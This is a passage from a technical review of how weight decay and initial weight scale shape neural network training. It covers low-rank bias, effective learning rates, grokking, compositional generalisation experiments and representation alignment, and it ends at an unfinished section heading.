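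Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, describe another route to low rank that does not need a product. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank one, so a batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. Weight decay makes old updates fade, so the current weights are close to a sum of recent low-rank updates. The resulting bound on the rank grows with the batch size and shrinks as ηλ rises. The bound is very loose, since for a batch of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and their λ at 0.0005, it is in the millions, far above the width of any ordinary layer.

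Galanti and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the bound. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, rank fell as they increased the decay or the learning rate, and without decay the batch size hardly affected it. They call the effect of low rank on generalisation "marginal". Among networks that fit the training images perfectly, smaller batches gave lower rank and better test accuracy, but they also make the gradients noisier, which could improve accuracy by itself.

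Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Stronger decay gave lower effective rank, a measure based on how evenly the singular values are spread. With too much decay, all the weights collapsed towards zero, as expected from the formula max(s − λ, 0) when λ exceeds every signal. The amount of decay that caused this collapse varied with the task and architecture. Yunis suggests that very low rank may be unsuitable for language modelling, since a model has to memorise rare words.

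### Decay as a control on step size

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. If such a layer follows a weight matrix, doubling or halving all the weights in the matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. Weight decay therefore cannot make the function simpler just by shrinking these weights, and must work in some other way.

In a normalised layer, weight decay affects learning by changing the size of each training step relative to the weights. Doubling the weights of such a layer leaves its function unchanged, but a step of a given length then turns the weights through half the angle. In plain SGD the gradient also halves, so the relative step falls to a quarter. The effective learning rate, which measures how quickly the direction of the weights changes, is therefore η/‖w‖² for SGD. For Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the gradient's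 size, it is about η/‖w‖. Without decay, the weights tend to keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. Decay limits this growth, so the effective learning rate falls less.

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes where this process settles under AdamW. Each update adds on the order of η² to a squared weight, and decay removes an amount proportional to ηλw². These balance when a typical weight is about √(η/λ), and each step then changes the weight by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight is about 0.08 and each step changes it by just under 1%. Doubling λ has the same effect on this fraction as doubling η. Neither expression includes the initialisation scale, so a layer of width 2048 would approach the same weight size whether it started from the default standard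 deviation of 0.022 or from 0.00049.

Decay also determines how far back in training the current weights reach. Writing u for the update that the optimiser makes before decay, and applying the rule over n steps, gives

w_T = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ w_(T−n) + u_(T−1) + (1 − ηλ)u_(T−2) + … + (1 − ηλ)^(n−1) u_(T−n)

The final weights are thus a running sum of updates, each of which loses about 63% of its influence after 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 17,000 steps for the values above. Raising λ to 0.3 shortens this period to about 5,600 steps, so the weights depend on a smaller and more recent part of training.

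### Explicit constraint or change in the course of training?

D'Angelo and colleagues base their case against the explicit-constraint view on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same λ but different initial learning rates. They later lowered the rate to the same small value in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and were lowest in runs that started with large learning rates. So the penalised loss alone cannot explain the benefit of weight decay.

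D'Angelo and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on gradient noise. Even after a network classifies every training image correctly, larger weights can always reduce the usual classification loss further. Weight decay prevents this growth, so the loss stays above zero and the gradients from different batches continue to differ. They conjecture that this noise leads SGD to networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in their weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest at about 0.005. Above that value, sensitivity kept falling but test error rose, so this kind of regularisation can be too strong.

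Language models usually see each text about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with and without decay, and decay lowered the final training loss. They then trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate at every step to copy the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched. (This worked only at full numerical precision. In the 16-bit format common for large models, the runs without decay diverged.)

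The low-rank results are compatible with most of this, because Kobayashi and colleagues identify the minima of the penalised loss, while D'Angelo and colleagues study which minimum training reaches. Low rank can also arise through the training dynamics, as Galanti and colleagues describe. The disagreement is over D'Angelo and colleagues' stronger claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. In attention layers, decay acts as an explicit nuclear-norm penalty. The small improvement at λ = 0.1 may come from that penalty, although changing λ also alters the effective learning rate.

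A more direct test is to change the rank and hold the loss fixed. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) replaces the usual penalty with the nuclear norm of each weight matrix. In language models of 124 to 500 million parameters, this made the weights easier to compress to low rank at the same validation loss. Lower rank therefore does not necessarily improve in-distribution performance, which favours the account based on training dynamics. Lower rank could still affect out-of-distribution accuracy, because two models with the same loss curve or validation loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

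### How decay erases the initial weights

After T steps, the direct contribution of an initial weight to the final one has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^T, which is very nearly exp(−ηλT). If the learning rate changes during training, ηT becomes the sum of the learning rates over all steps. D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and 50,000 steps, give realistic values:

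| Learning rate | λ | Steps | ηλT | Initial weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Constant | 0.1 | 50,000 | 3.00 | 5% |
| Falling to a tenth (cosine) | 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.17 | 85% |
| Falling to a tenth (cosine) | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Falling to a tenth (cosine) | 0.3 | 50,000 | 4.95 | 0.7% |

The experiments used the cosine schedule, so a good part of the initial weights remains at a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and almost none at λ = 0.3.

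A fading initial weight may still have a lasting effect, because it influenced the early updates and may have led the network towards a particular solution. In the model of Woodworth and colleagues, with its coefficients uᵢ² − vᵢ², decay removes this effect too. It shrinks both weights equally, so their product, which would otherwise stay at α², becomes α² exp(−2ηλT), while their ratio still depends only on a weighted sum of the training inputs. As long as the model continues to fit its data, its solution is the one it would have reached without decay from the smaller starting size

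α exp(−ηλT)

In this model, then, weight decay and small initial weights are two ways of reaching the same solution, and decay simply takes longer.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the initialisation scale still matters after training in practical image networks. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from 25 initialisation scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten random seeds each. For each optimiser they then took the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy. At a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate, the results were:

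| Optimiser | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 |
| Adam (no decay) | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon (a newer optimiser) | 4.0 |

With SGD, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial weight scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted over 99.5% of its training images. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this gap. Adam did as well without weight decay as AdamW did with it, so in these runs most of the reduction in the gap came from how the optimiser scales its steps.

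Decay could do the same for SGD if the learning rate was high enough. With a tenfold higher learning rate and λ = 0.001, Das and colleagues estimate ηλT at 0.94, which makes exp(−ηλT) 39%, and the spread was 17.4 points. With λ = 0.005, they estimate ηλT at 4.7, which makes the factor 1%, and the spread was below 1 point. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe with decay and momentum reduced the spread to 0.0 points and reached 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study.

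Part of the large spread under SGD may come from the size of the training steps rather than from the difference between lazy and rich training. These networks use normalisation layers, so making the initial weights 25 times larger makes the effective learning rate at the start of training 625 times lower under SGD and about 25 times lower under Adam.

These results weaken any general claim that small initial weights improve the final network. Das and colleagues conclude that, with enough regularisation, designing initial weights to improve final accuracy brings little benefit, although good initial weights still make training stable. Their evidence covers only CIFAR-10, normalised ResNets and ID accuracy. A transformer could respond differently, and networks with equal ID accuracy could still perform differently on OOD data. When an experiment with AdamW finds a lasting effect of initialisation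 scale, ηλT is worth checking. If it is well below 1, the initial weights largely remain. If it is 5 or more, weight decay has removed them, so the effect must come from something that happened early in training.

### Grokking: large initial weights meet weight decay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables such as addition modulo a prime number. The networks soon fitted their training examples but failed on held-out ones for thousands more steps, then abruptly improved. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) produced the same delay on other kinds of data by enlarging the initial weights. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain the delay as a change of implicit bias during training, from an early lazy phase to a later rich one.

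The two-feature example, with training input (2, 1) and label 2, shows how such a delay can arise. With α = 1 and both η and λ at 0.01, the model fits this example within a few dozen steps. It then moves slowly towards the sparse solution as decay reduces the effective starting size:

| Step | Effective starting size | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after fitting | 1 | 0.394 |
| 23,000 | 0.1 | 0.097 |
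| 46,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The training error stays close to zero throughout. If feature 1 is the cause, the correct output is 0, and the model generalises long after it has fitted the data. If feature 2 is the cause, the correct output is 2, and the same process makes the model worse. A model that starts with α = 0.01 has no such delay because it reaches the sparse solution when it first fits the example.

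In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism for deeper networks without bias terms, trained on squared error. Once the network has fitted the data, weight decay holds its outputs slightly below their targets. In a two-layer network, the missing fraction of a pattern is 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and Λ is the pattern's strength in the tangent kernel. With λ = 0.01, 2% of a pattern of strength 1 is missing, compared with 50% of a pattern of strength 0.02. These errors continue to drive feature learning, and in modular addition they strengthen the patterns that the rule requires.

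The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). It also predicts that decay above a critical strength prevents generalisation, and that still stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the data at all. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a grid of 7,560 trained networks with different learning rates and decay strengths, and a similar one in a small transformer. But they point out that some linear models with fixed features also generalise late, with a delay that depends on ηλ in the same way, so the timing alone does not prove that a network has moved from the lazy to the rich regime.

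Low rank often accompanies grokking, but it is less clear whether it causes grokking. Yunis observed that validation loss dropped just as the weight matrices became low-rank, both in modular addition and in a 12-layer network trained on MNIST. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a later drop in rank for Dyck, a bracket-matching task, and SCAN, which involves translating simple commands into sequences of actions. Under weight decay, one singular value came to dominate the others in the attention weights, but mostly after the network had generalised. In these tasks, at least, the drop in rank looks like a later effect of continued decay.

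Results differ on how much networks need weight decay to generalise. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports grokking in 24 of 24 runs with decay and only 1 of 24 without it. But Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer network on modular addition without decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that the network generalises when it learns the symmetries of the task, such as x + y = y + x, and that decay mainly simplifies the internal representation afterwards. A loss term that rewards agreement with these symmetries made the network generalise up to a hundred times sooner.

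The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Hwang and Park trained on 80% of all pairs, so about four in five held-out sums appeared in the training set in reverse order. Yunis also saw generalisation without decay when training on 90% of the data. Decay may matter more when the examples determine the rule less completely. In modular addition, the held-out pairs are usually a random sample from the same table, so even perfect accuracy on them is an in-distribution result. Tests of compositional generalisation instead leave out chosen combinations, and researchers have also varied the timing of decay in these tests.

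## Learning rules that apply to unseen combinations

The most direct support for small initial weights and strong weight decay comes from tests on combinations left out of training. Because the experimenters choose these combinations, they know that the network has never seen them and which answer each possible rule would give.

### Four operations and two missing pairs

Zhang and colleagues designed a task that a network can fit either by learning four operations or by memorising what each pair of operations does. Letters stand for the operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Each input is a sequence of nine symbols with two of these letters side by side, and the network must apply them in turn to the number just before them. The other six numbers are distractions. For example, the input

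23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72

has the answer 29, because 23 + 5 = 28 and 28 + 1 = 29.

The four letters make 16 ordered pairs. Training covers 14 of them, and the OOD test uses the other two, (c, d) and (d, c). If the number is 50, the correct answer for both is 40. No training pair subtracts 10, so the network cannot copy this change from another pair. It could infer the change from (c, c), which subtracts 4 in training, and (d, d), which subtracts 16. But a network that stores a separate change for each pair fits the training data just as well, and it has no stored change for (c, d) or (d, c).

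Zhang and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on 900,000 such sequences, using AdamW. They first held λ at 0.01 and varied γ, then varied both in a grid with three runs per combination. The results fell into three phases. The example values of γ below come from a two-layer version of the model at λ = 0.01.

| Initial weights | Example γ | Accuracy on seen pairs (ID) | Accuracy on unseen pairs (OOD) |
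|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.2 | Poor | Poor |
| Medium | 0.5 | Good | Poor |
| Small | 0.8 | Good | Good |

Stronger weight decay moved networks through the phases in the same direction as smaller initial weights. In the poor ID region, accuracy on seen pairs was below 90%, so those networks are not useful for testing a claim about networks that fit familiar data equally well. The claim holds between medium and small initial weights, where both groups had good ID accuracy but only the networks with small initial weights handled the unseen pairs.

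Within the medium phase, the networks' mistakes also changed with γ. Networks with larger initial weights treated (c, d) and (d, c) as unrelated, while those with smaller weights mostly gave the same wrong answer to both. So as the initial weights shrink, networks learn the symmetry between the two orders before the separate operations.

Weight decay did little to erase the initial weights in these runs. The training schedule implies about 92,000 steps at an average learning rate of about 0.00008. With λ = 0.01, ηλT is therefore about 0.07, and weight decay leaves about 93% of each initial weight at the end of training. Large initial weights could therefore make the network more likely to memorise, and the random values that remain could also disturb its answers on unfamiliar pairs.

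An earlier version of the task included a misleading clue. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to subtract 6 for one order of the last two operations, although applying both operations subtracts 10, and left only the opposite order out of training. For that unseen order, networks with small initial weights subtracted 10, while those with larger initial weights subtracted 6, as they had been trained to do for the other order. The training data give some reason for either answer, and the paper acknowledges that the unseen pair has no natural correct one, so the experiment measures which way networks prefer to generalise, not whether they succeed. The reported results use the best of nine learning rates, chosen separately for each type of answer, so they show what networks can do at each initialisation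 scale more than what they typically do.

In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested weight decay separately, using three-layer networks with γ fixed at 0.5. They varied λ from 0.003 to 0.3 and the peak learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0006. Raising either made the networks follow the rule more often on unseen pairs. On the stated schedule, ηλT runs from about 0.008 to about 8, so the mildest combination keeps over 99% of each initial weight and the strongest keeps less than 0.1%. This fits the idea that weight decay can compensate for large initial weights by gradually shrinking them, although a higher learning rate has other effects too.

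### Signs of separate operations inside the network

Zhang and colleagues masked some of the attention connections between positions in two-layer networks to find out how the networks reached correct answers on two missing pairs.

With the number hidden, the output could depend only on the letters and the distractions. In networks with large initial weights, the outputs for different pairs overlapped. In the medium phase, each pair formed its own cluster, and the clusters for mirror-image pairs merged as γ increased. But merged clusters do not prove that a network has learned the four operations, because it could still be storing one change for each unordered pair.

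Hiding the second letter distinguishes these possibilities. The inputs (30, a), (34, b), (37, c) and (43, d) all give 35 after one operation, so a network that represents single operations should treat them alike. The outputs for such inputs were highly similar with small initial weights, but not in the medium phase, even in networks that had learned the symmetry.

The 2024 paper traces how information flows through similar networks. In networks that followed the rule, the first layer carried the number to each of the two letters separately, and the second layer combined the results. In those that copied the mirror-image pair, the first layer combined the letters and the second brought in the number. The rule-following network therefore seems to apply the two operations in parallel rather than in sequence. This works because all four operations are additions or subtractions, so their effects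 can be summed.

Zhang and colleagues link the phases to complexity, which they measure with the stable rank of the first attention layer's query matrix. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or 1.33, and one with four equal values has a stable rank of 4. The stable rank fell from phase to phase as OOD accuracy improved, and was fairly constant within each phase. The neurons' weight vectors also condensed into fewer directions.

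The fall in stable rank is weaker evidence than it looks. A large square matrix of random weights has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, and at λ = 0.01 most of the initial randomness remains after training. Larger initial weights would therefore raise the stable rank even if training added the same structure to every network. Stable rank stays constant within phases, which suggests that this effect is not the whole explanation, but does not show that low rank causes the better answers.

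### Language, sums and generated images

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on several established tests. In SCAN, the command-translation task, they showed the network "turn left" only as a command on its own, then tested it on longer commands containing "turn left". In COGS, which involves translating English sentences into logical form, the OOD sentences followed different rules of combination from the training sentences. On both tests, networks with small initial weights and strong decay did better than those with large initial weights and weak decay at every size of training set. The COGS result is more informative because, with 20,000 training examples, both kinds of network exceeded 99% ID accuracy but still differed clearly in OOD accuracy.

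These experiments changed the two settings together, so they cannot show which one helped. The same is true of the experiments on PrOntoQA, a synthetic test in which the network judges whether a chain of reasoning about categories is correct. Networks with γ = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 learned faster and scored higher than networks with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 trained on the same amount of data. In the γ = 0.5 group, learning slowed as the training set grew and then sped up again, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a switch from memorising to reasoning once there was too much to memorise. They describe no shift between training and test problems, so this is an in-distribution (ID) result.

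In the addition experiment, networks learned to add numbers from 0 to 999 but never saw a sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. This gap covers about 4% of all possible sums and prevents the network from copying the answer to a nearby example. Zhang and colleagues report that small initial weights or large weight decay generally led to good results inside the gap, whereas networks with the opposite settings did not generalise perfectly. The finding also held in runs that fine-tuned a published GPT-2 model, where only weight decay can explain a difference because the starting weights were already fixed.

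In their concept-graph experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied only the initial weights of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model had to draw objects of a requested colour, shape and size. It trained on four of the eight possible combinations, and the only circle among them was large and blue. When asked for a small red circle, a model with default initial weights drew a triangle. As the researchers reduced the initial weights, the model began to draw circles instead. This extends the finding beyond language and arithmetic, although the evidence is a series of sample images for two unseen combinations, without a measured accuracy.

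### How token embeddings could favour rules

Condensation explains why small initial weights favour simple solutions, but not why those solutions should be rules. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) study token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent symbols inside a transformer, to find out why.

The training set mixed two kinds of task. Symbols 11 to 20 followed a rule in which the answer was the number before them plus the values of the two symbols. For symbols 1 to 10, each combination of a number and two symbols had a random answer that the model had to memorise. With γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned both tasks at about the same speed and made no progress on two unseen pairs of rule symbols. With γ = 0.8, it learned the rule much sooner than the random answers, and its loss on the unseen pairs also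 fell.

When all the weights are tiny, the network gives every possible answer nearly the same probability. In a simplified network, Yao and colleagues show that the embedding w_s of a symbol s then changes at the rate

dw_s/dt = r_s (P_s − 1/V) M

where r_s is the share of the data containing s, V is the number of possible answers, and M depends on the later layers' weights. P_s lists how often each answer is correct when s appears in the input. Since r_s only sets the speed and M is the same for every symbol, the direction of each embedding's early movement depends only on P_s.

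For a rule symbol, P_s depends on the symbol's value. The numbers in the task run from 21 to 120, with an average of 70.5, and the other rule symbol averages 15.5. The correct answer therefore averages about 97 when symbol 11 is present and about 106 when symbol 20 is present. The embeddings of the rule symbols soon move apart, but those with nearby values stay closer together. For a memorised symbol, the answers are spread evenly over the whole range, regardless of the symbol. All ten embeddings move in the same direction at first, and the network has trouble distinguishing them.

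In another experiment, Yao and colleagues compared two memorising tasks, one with random answers from the same range for all symbols and one with random answers from a range that depended on the symbols. The network learned the second much faster, although neither followed a rule. The advantage is therefore not specific to rules, and small initial weights seem to favour symbols that have distinctive answers. Many rules have such symbols, but this mechanism should not speed up the learning of a rule whose symbols all share the same spread of answers.

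The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Yao and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with γ = 0.8 on a mixture of PrOntoQA and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the loss fell faster on PrOntoQA. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between token embeddings (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) was 0.123 for PrOntoQA and 0.531 for TinyStories. These results agree with the theory, but there was no matching run with larger initial weights, so PrOntoQA may just be easier to predict whatever the size of the initial weights.

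### A task that favours moderate initial weights

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) reached a different conclusion with a related task. The task has 16 keys and eight letters, and each letter stands for a fixed, randomly chosen permutation of the keys. The network receives a key and two letters, and must apply the two permutations to the key in order. Training uses every key with 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of letters (720 examples), which leaves no examples of those pairs for a separate ID test. The other 19 pairs form the OOD test.

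Ali trained two-layer transformers of width 64 with AdamW and scaled the default initial weights by a multiplier m. Without weight decay, out-of-distribution accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.17 at every m. Ali calls this chance level, although random guessing among 16 keys would score 0.06. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, peaked at 0.90 with m = 0.8 and weight decay λ = 0.001. The best region covered m from about 0.8 to 1.1. With m of at least 0.7, raising λ to 0.003 or more brought accuracy back to chance level.

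A larger set of runs at m = 0.8, with eight seeds for each value of λ, shows the same peak. It also includes the participation ratio of the attention layers' value matrices early in training. This ratio is another measure of how many directions a matrix uses, and its maximum here is 64.

| λ | Participation ratio | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 0.93 |
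| 0.003 | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 0.11 |

The networks that generalise best have an intermediate participation ratio. This is evidence against a simple link between lower complexity and better generalisation, which the steady fall in stable rank might suggest.

To test the initial weights more thoroughly, Ali ran 12 seeds at each of several scales, applying decay during one favourable part of training. All 12 networks exceeded 0.5 OOD accuracy at both m = 1.1 and m = 0.7, with averages of 0.97 and 0.85 respectively. At m = 0.5, only eight did, and the average was 0.64. The count alone is not decisive, because if four of the 24 networks at m = 0.5 and m = 1.1 were bound to fail regardless of scale, all four would fall in the same group about 9% of the time. But the steady decline in the averages also suggests that scale matters. Some networks at m = 0.5 reached 0.99, so the good solution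 still exists at that scale, but a single run is less likely to reach it.

Ali's explanation is that the speed of memorising does not depend on m, while rule learning slows in proportion to m² because two weight matrices have to grow together. This resembles the slow escape from a saddle point. However, the simplified model behind the explanation is a poor match for the task. Its rule-learning part multiplies one shared matrix by a single number for each pair of letters, so for a given key it can only rescale the same output and cannot represent different permutations. The model's agreement with the experiments is therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

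### The timing of weight decay

Ali also varied when decay was active, keeping m at 0.8 and the total amount of decay fixed. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and the partial schedules applied decay for 5,000 of them, with λ = 0.004.

| Period with weight decay | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All steps, at λ = 0.001 | 0.91 |

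Applying weight decay for a quarter of training (5,000 steps) worked as well as applying it throughout, as long as that period did not start at the very beginning. Starting it at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61, and starting it at step 400 raised it to 0.93.

Ali concludes that early decay has no effect because memorising and rule learning have not yet separated. This cannot fully explain the results, because 5,000-step periods of decay starting at step 0 and step 400 share 4,600 steps. Decay in the first 400 steps cannot be causing the failure either, since constant decay includes those steps and still works. All the successful schedules include some decay after step 5,000, so the results may show that decay has to continue until the network has memorised a good deal, rather than that there is a critical window with a definite start and end.

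The timing effect also appeared in four-layer networks, but less reliably. Decay in the middle of training gave average accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54, compared with 0.10 for early decay and 0.15 for constant decay. In two-layer networks trained using SGD with momentum, the averages were 0.99 for decay in the middle of training, 0.32 for early decay and 0.52 for constant decay. There is a lot of uncertainty in these averages because each condition had only three seeds. For example, constant decay with AdamW averaged 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another with the same settings.

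Two further tests did not reproduce the effect. In modular addition with 67 numbers, constant decay reached 95% held-out accuracy at about step 700, while decay applied only between 10% and 60% of training took until about step 3,500. Part of this delay occurs because the limited schedule starts without decay. Both schedules eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the held-out sums are an in-distribution test in any case.

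On SCAN, Ali used "jump" as the command that appears only by itself in training. No schedule produced a fully correct sequence on the longer test commands. The share of correct individual symbols was 0.49 without decay and between 0.55 and 0.57 with it. Zhang and colleagues' better result on SCAN is compatible with this because they used "turn left", whose action also occurs in training commands such as "walk left", while the action for jumping occurs only in the one isolated command. Ali's SCAN networks were also only 32 units wide, and all started at m = 0.8, so the experiment did not test small initial weights.

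### How far the two sets of results conflict

Both groups call their initial weights small or large, but their ranges differ. The next table puts both ranges on one scale, using the width of 400 that the 2024 paper gives for its two-layer networks.

| Experiment | Standard deviation | Multiplier m | Exponent γ | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 0.050 | 1 | 0.5 | Copies the mirror-image pair |
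| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 0.0083 | 0.17 | 0.8 | Follows the rule |
| Ali | 0.138 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 12 of 12 succeed |
| Ali | 0.088 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 succeed |
| Ali | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 8 of 12 succeed |

Ali's "small" weights are half the default size, while Zhang and colleagues' are a sixth of it, so Ali's 12-seed runs do not reach the scale at which Zhang and colleagues report their clearest success. This difference does not fully explain the disagreement, because the two tasks give opposite results even near the default scale. Ali's networks do well there and get worse as the weights shrink, while Zhang and colleagues' networks fail there and improve with smaller weights.

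The difference in training time does not settle the question either. Ali's networks trained for 20,000 steps and Zhang and colleagues' for about 92,000, but Ali's learning rate of 0.003 was more than ten times higher. Since AdamW's steps scale with the learning rate, Ali's networks had more opportunity to outgrow small initial weights. Longer runs at m = 0.5 would show whether the four failed runs only needed more training.

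A better explanation is the difference between the tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' task, each letter shifts the answer by a different amount, so the letters have distinctive answers and small initial weights help the network distinguish them. In Ali's task, a permutation sends the 16 keys to 16 different places, so every key is the correct answer equally often whichever letter is present. The mechanism that Yao and colleagues describe therefore gives the network no early help in distinguishing the letters. Permutations also cannot be summed, so the network must finish the first operation before starting the second. A network with tiny weights must learn both steps before either is useful.

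The weight decay results are harder to reconcile. Under the update rule in Ali's paper, λ = 0.003 removes only about 13% of an initial weight over 15,000 steps, yet OOD accuracy collapses. In the 2024 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, networks lost far more of their initial weights and generally improved. If Ali's code applied λ without multiplying it by the learning rate, λ = 0.003 would correspond to a value of 1 in the usual convention, and a collapse would be unsurprising. Ali also describes the failed networks both as memorising and as over-regularised, which are different failures. A network that can no longer fit its training data doesn't show which solution weight decay leads to.

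Ali's findings refute the advice that smaller initial weights are always better for generalising to unseen combinations. They do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results on arithmetic, but they suggest that those results depend on properties that many rules lack.

### When weight decay changes the rule

In all these experiments, the researchers know which rule they want the network to learn. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a case in which two reasonable rules fit the training data perfectly. Their networks classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every valid training string satisfies both rules, and every invalid one breaks both. The OOD strings, such as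 "())(", have equal numbers of brackets but are wrongly nested, so they are valid under the counting rule only.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and λ set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01, using 15 combinations of random seeds for each configuration. All the networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but their out-of-distribution behaviour fell into distinct groups, mostly close to one rule or the other.

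Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Li and colleagues count rejecting the OOD strings as correct, so by their measure decay improved OOD accuracy in two-layer networks and reduced it in the others. If they had chosen counting as the correct rule, these effects would have been reversed. The study did not vary the initialisation scale, but its comparison of weight decay is close to ideal because ID accuracy was almost equal and the other settings were balanced.

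Decay had one effect that was more clearly an improvement. Some one-layer networks trained without it judged the OOD strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut misclassifies half of the invalid training strings, so these networks cannot have relied on it for the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they had seen. All the one-layer networks trained with decay followed the counting rule instead. Decay may therefore remove leftover shortcuts quite generally, while the rule that remains depends on the architecture and the task.

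## Changes in internal representations

A layer's representation of an input is the list of signals that its neurons produce. Small initial weights and strong weight decay both change these representations, and researchers often describe the result as better "alignment". They use the word for three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Alignment is high when |
|---|---|
| Examples of the same class, in one network | their gradients or representations point in similar directions |
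| Representations, gradients and weights, in one layer | all three use the same directions to the same degree |
| Separately trained networks | inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other |

A network can score high on one of these and low on another, and none of them is a measure of accuracy.

### Examples of the same class

In an early study, *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) linked initial weights to alignment. They trained two-layer networks on three image collections without weight decay, varying only the initial size of the first layer's weights. Every network fitted its training images perfectly. In networks whose neurons output the sine of their input, larger initial weights lowered test accuracy, down to chance level.

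The sine function makes the reason easy to see. If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation σ and stay close to their starting values, the similarity between the hidden representations of two images x and x′ is at most proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

For two images at distance 1, this factor is 0.61 when σ = 1 and about 0.000004 when σ = 5. With large initial weights, a training step on one image therefore has almost no effect on the network's output for the others, so the network can only memorise.

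Mehta and colleagues measure this with the gradients gᵢ of the individual examples in a class:

Ω = (average of gᵢ · gⱼ over pairs) / (average of ‖gᵢ‖)²

Ω is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they are at right angles to each other. The same formula can be applied to hidden representations, and Ω fell in both cases as the initial weights grew.

ReLU networks showed a milder form of the same pattern. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network only scales up its outputs, so Mehta and colleagues trace the effect to the loss function. With ten classes and outputs near zero, the network assigns each class a probability of 0.1. The gradient with respect to the outputs is then −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others, so it is identical for all examples of a class. With very large outputs, the network initially assigns each example a probability near 1 for a random class.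 Examples it classifies correctly have almost no gradient, and two examples of the same class that are assigned to different wrong classes have gradients with a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

Alignment between examples also rose when Mehta and colleagues switched to better image architectures, and it fell when they shuffled the labels. Shrinking the initial weights generally increased alignment, but below a certain size it stopped improving accuracy. All their accuracy results are for in-distribution data. *Neural Coherence* (2025) reports that a related measure, the alignment of gradients between tasks, did not always track out-of-distribution generalisation in a wider set of experiments, although earlier work had linked the two.

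### Representations, gradients and weights in one layer

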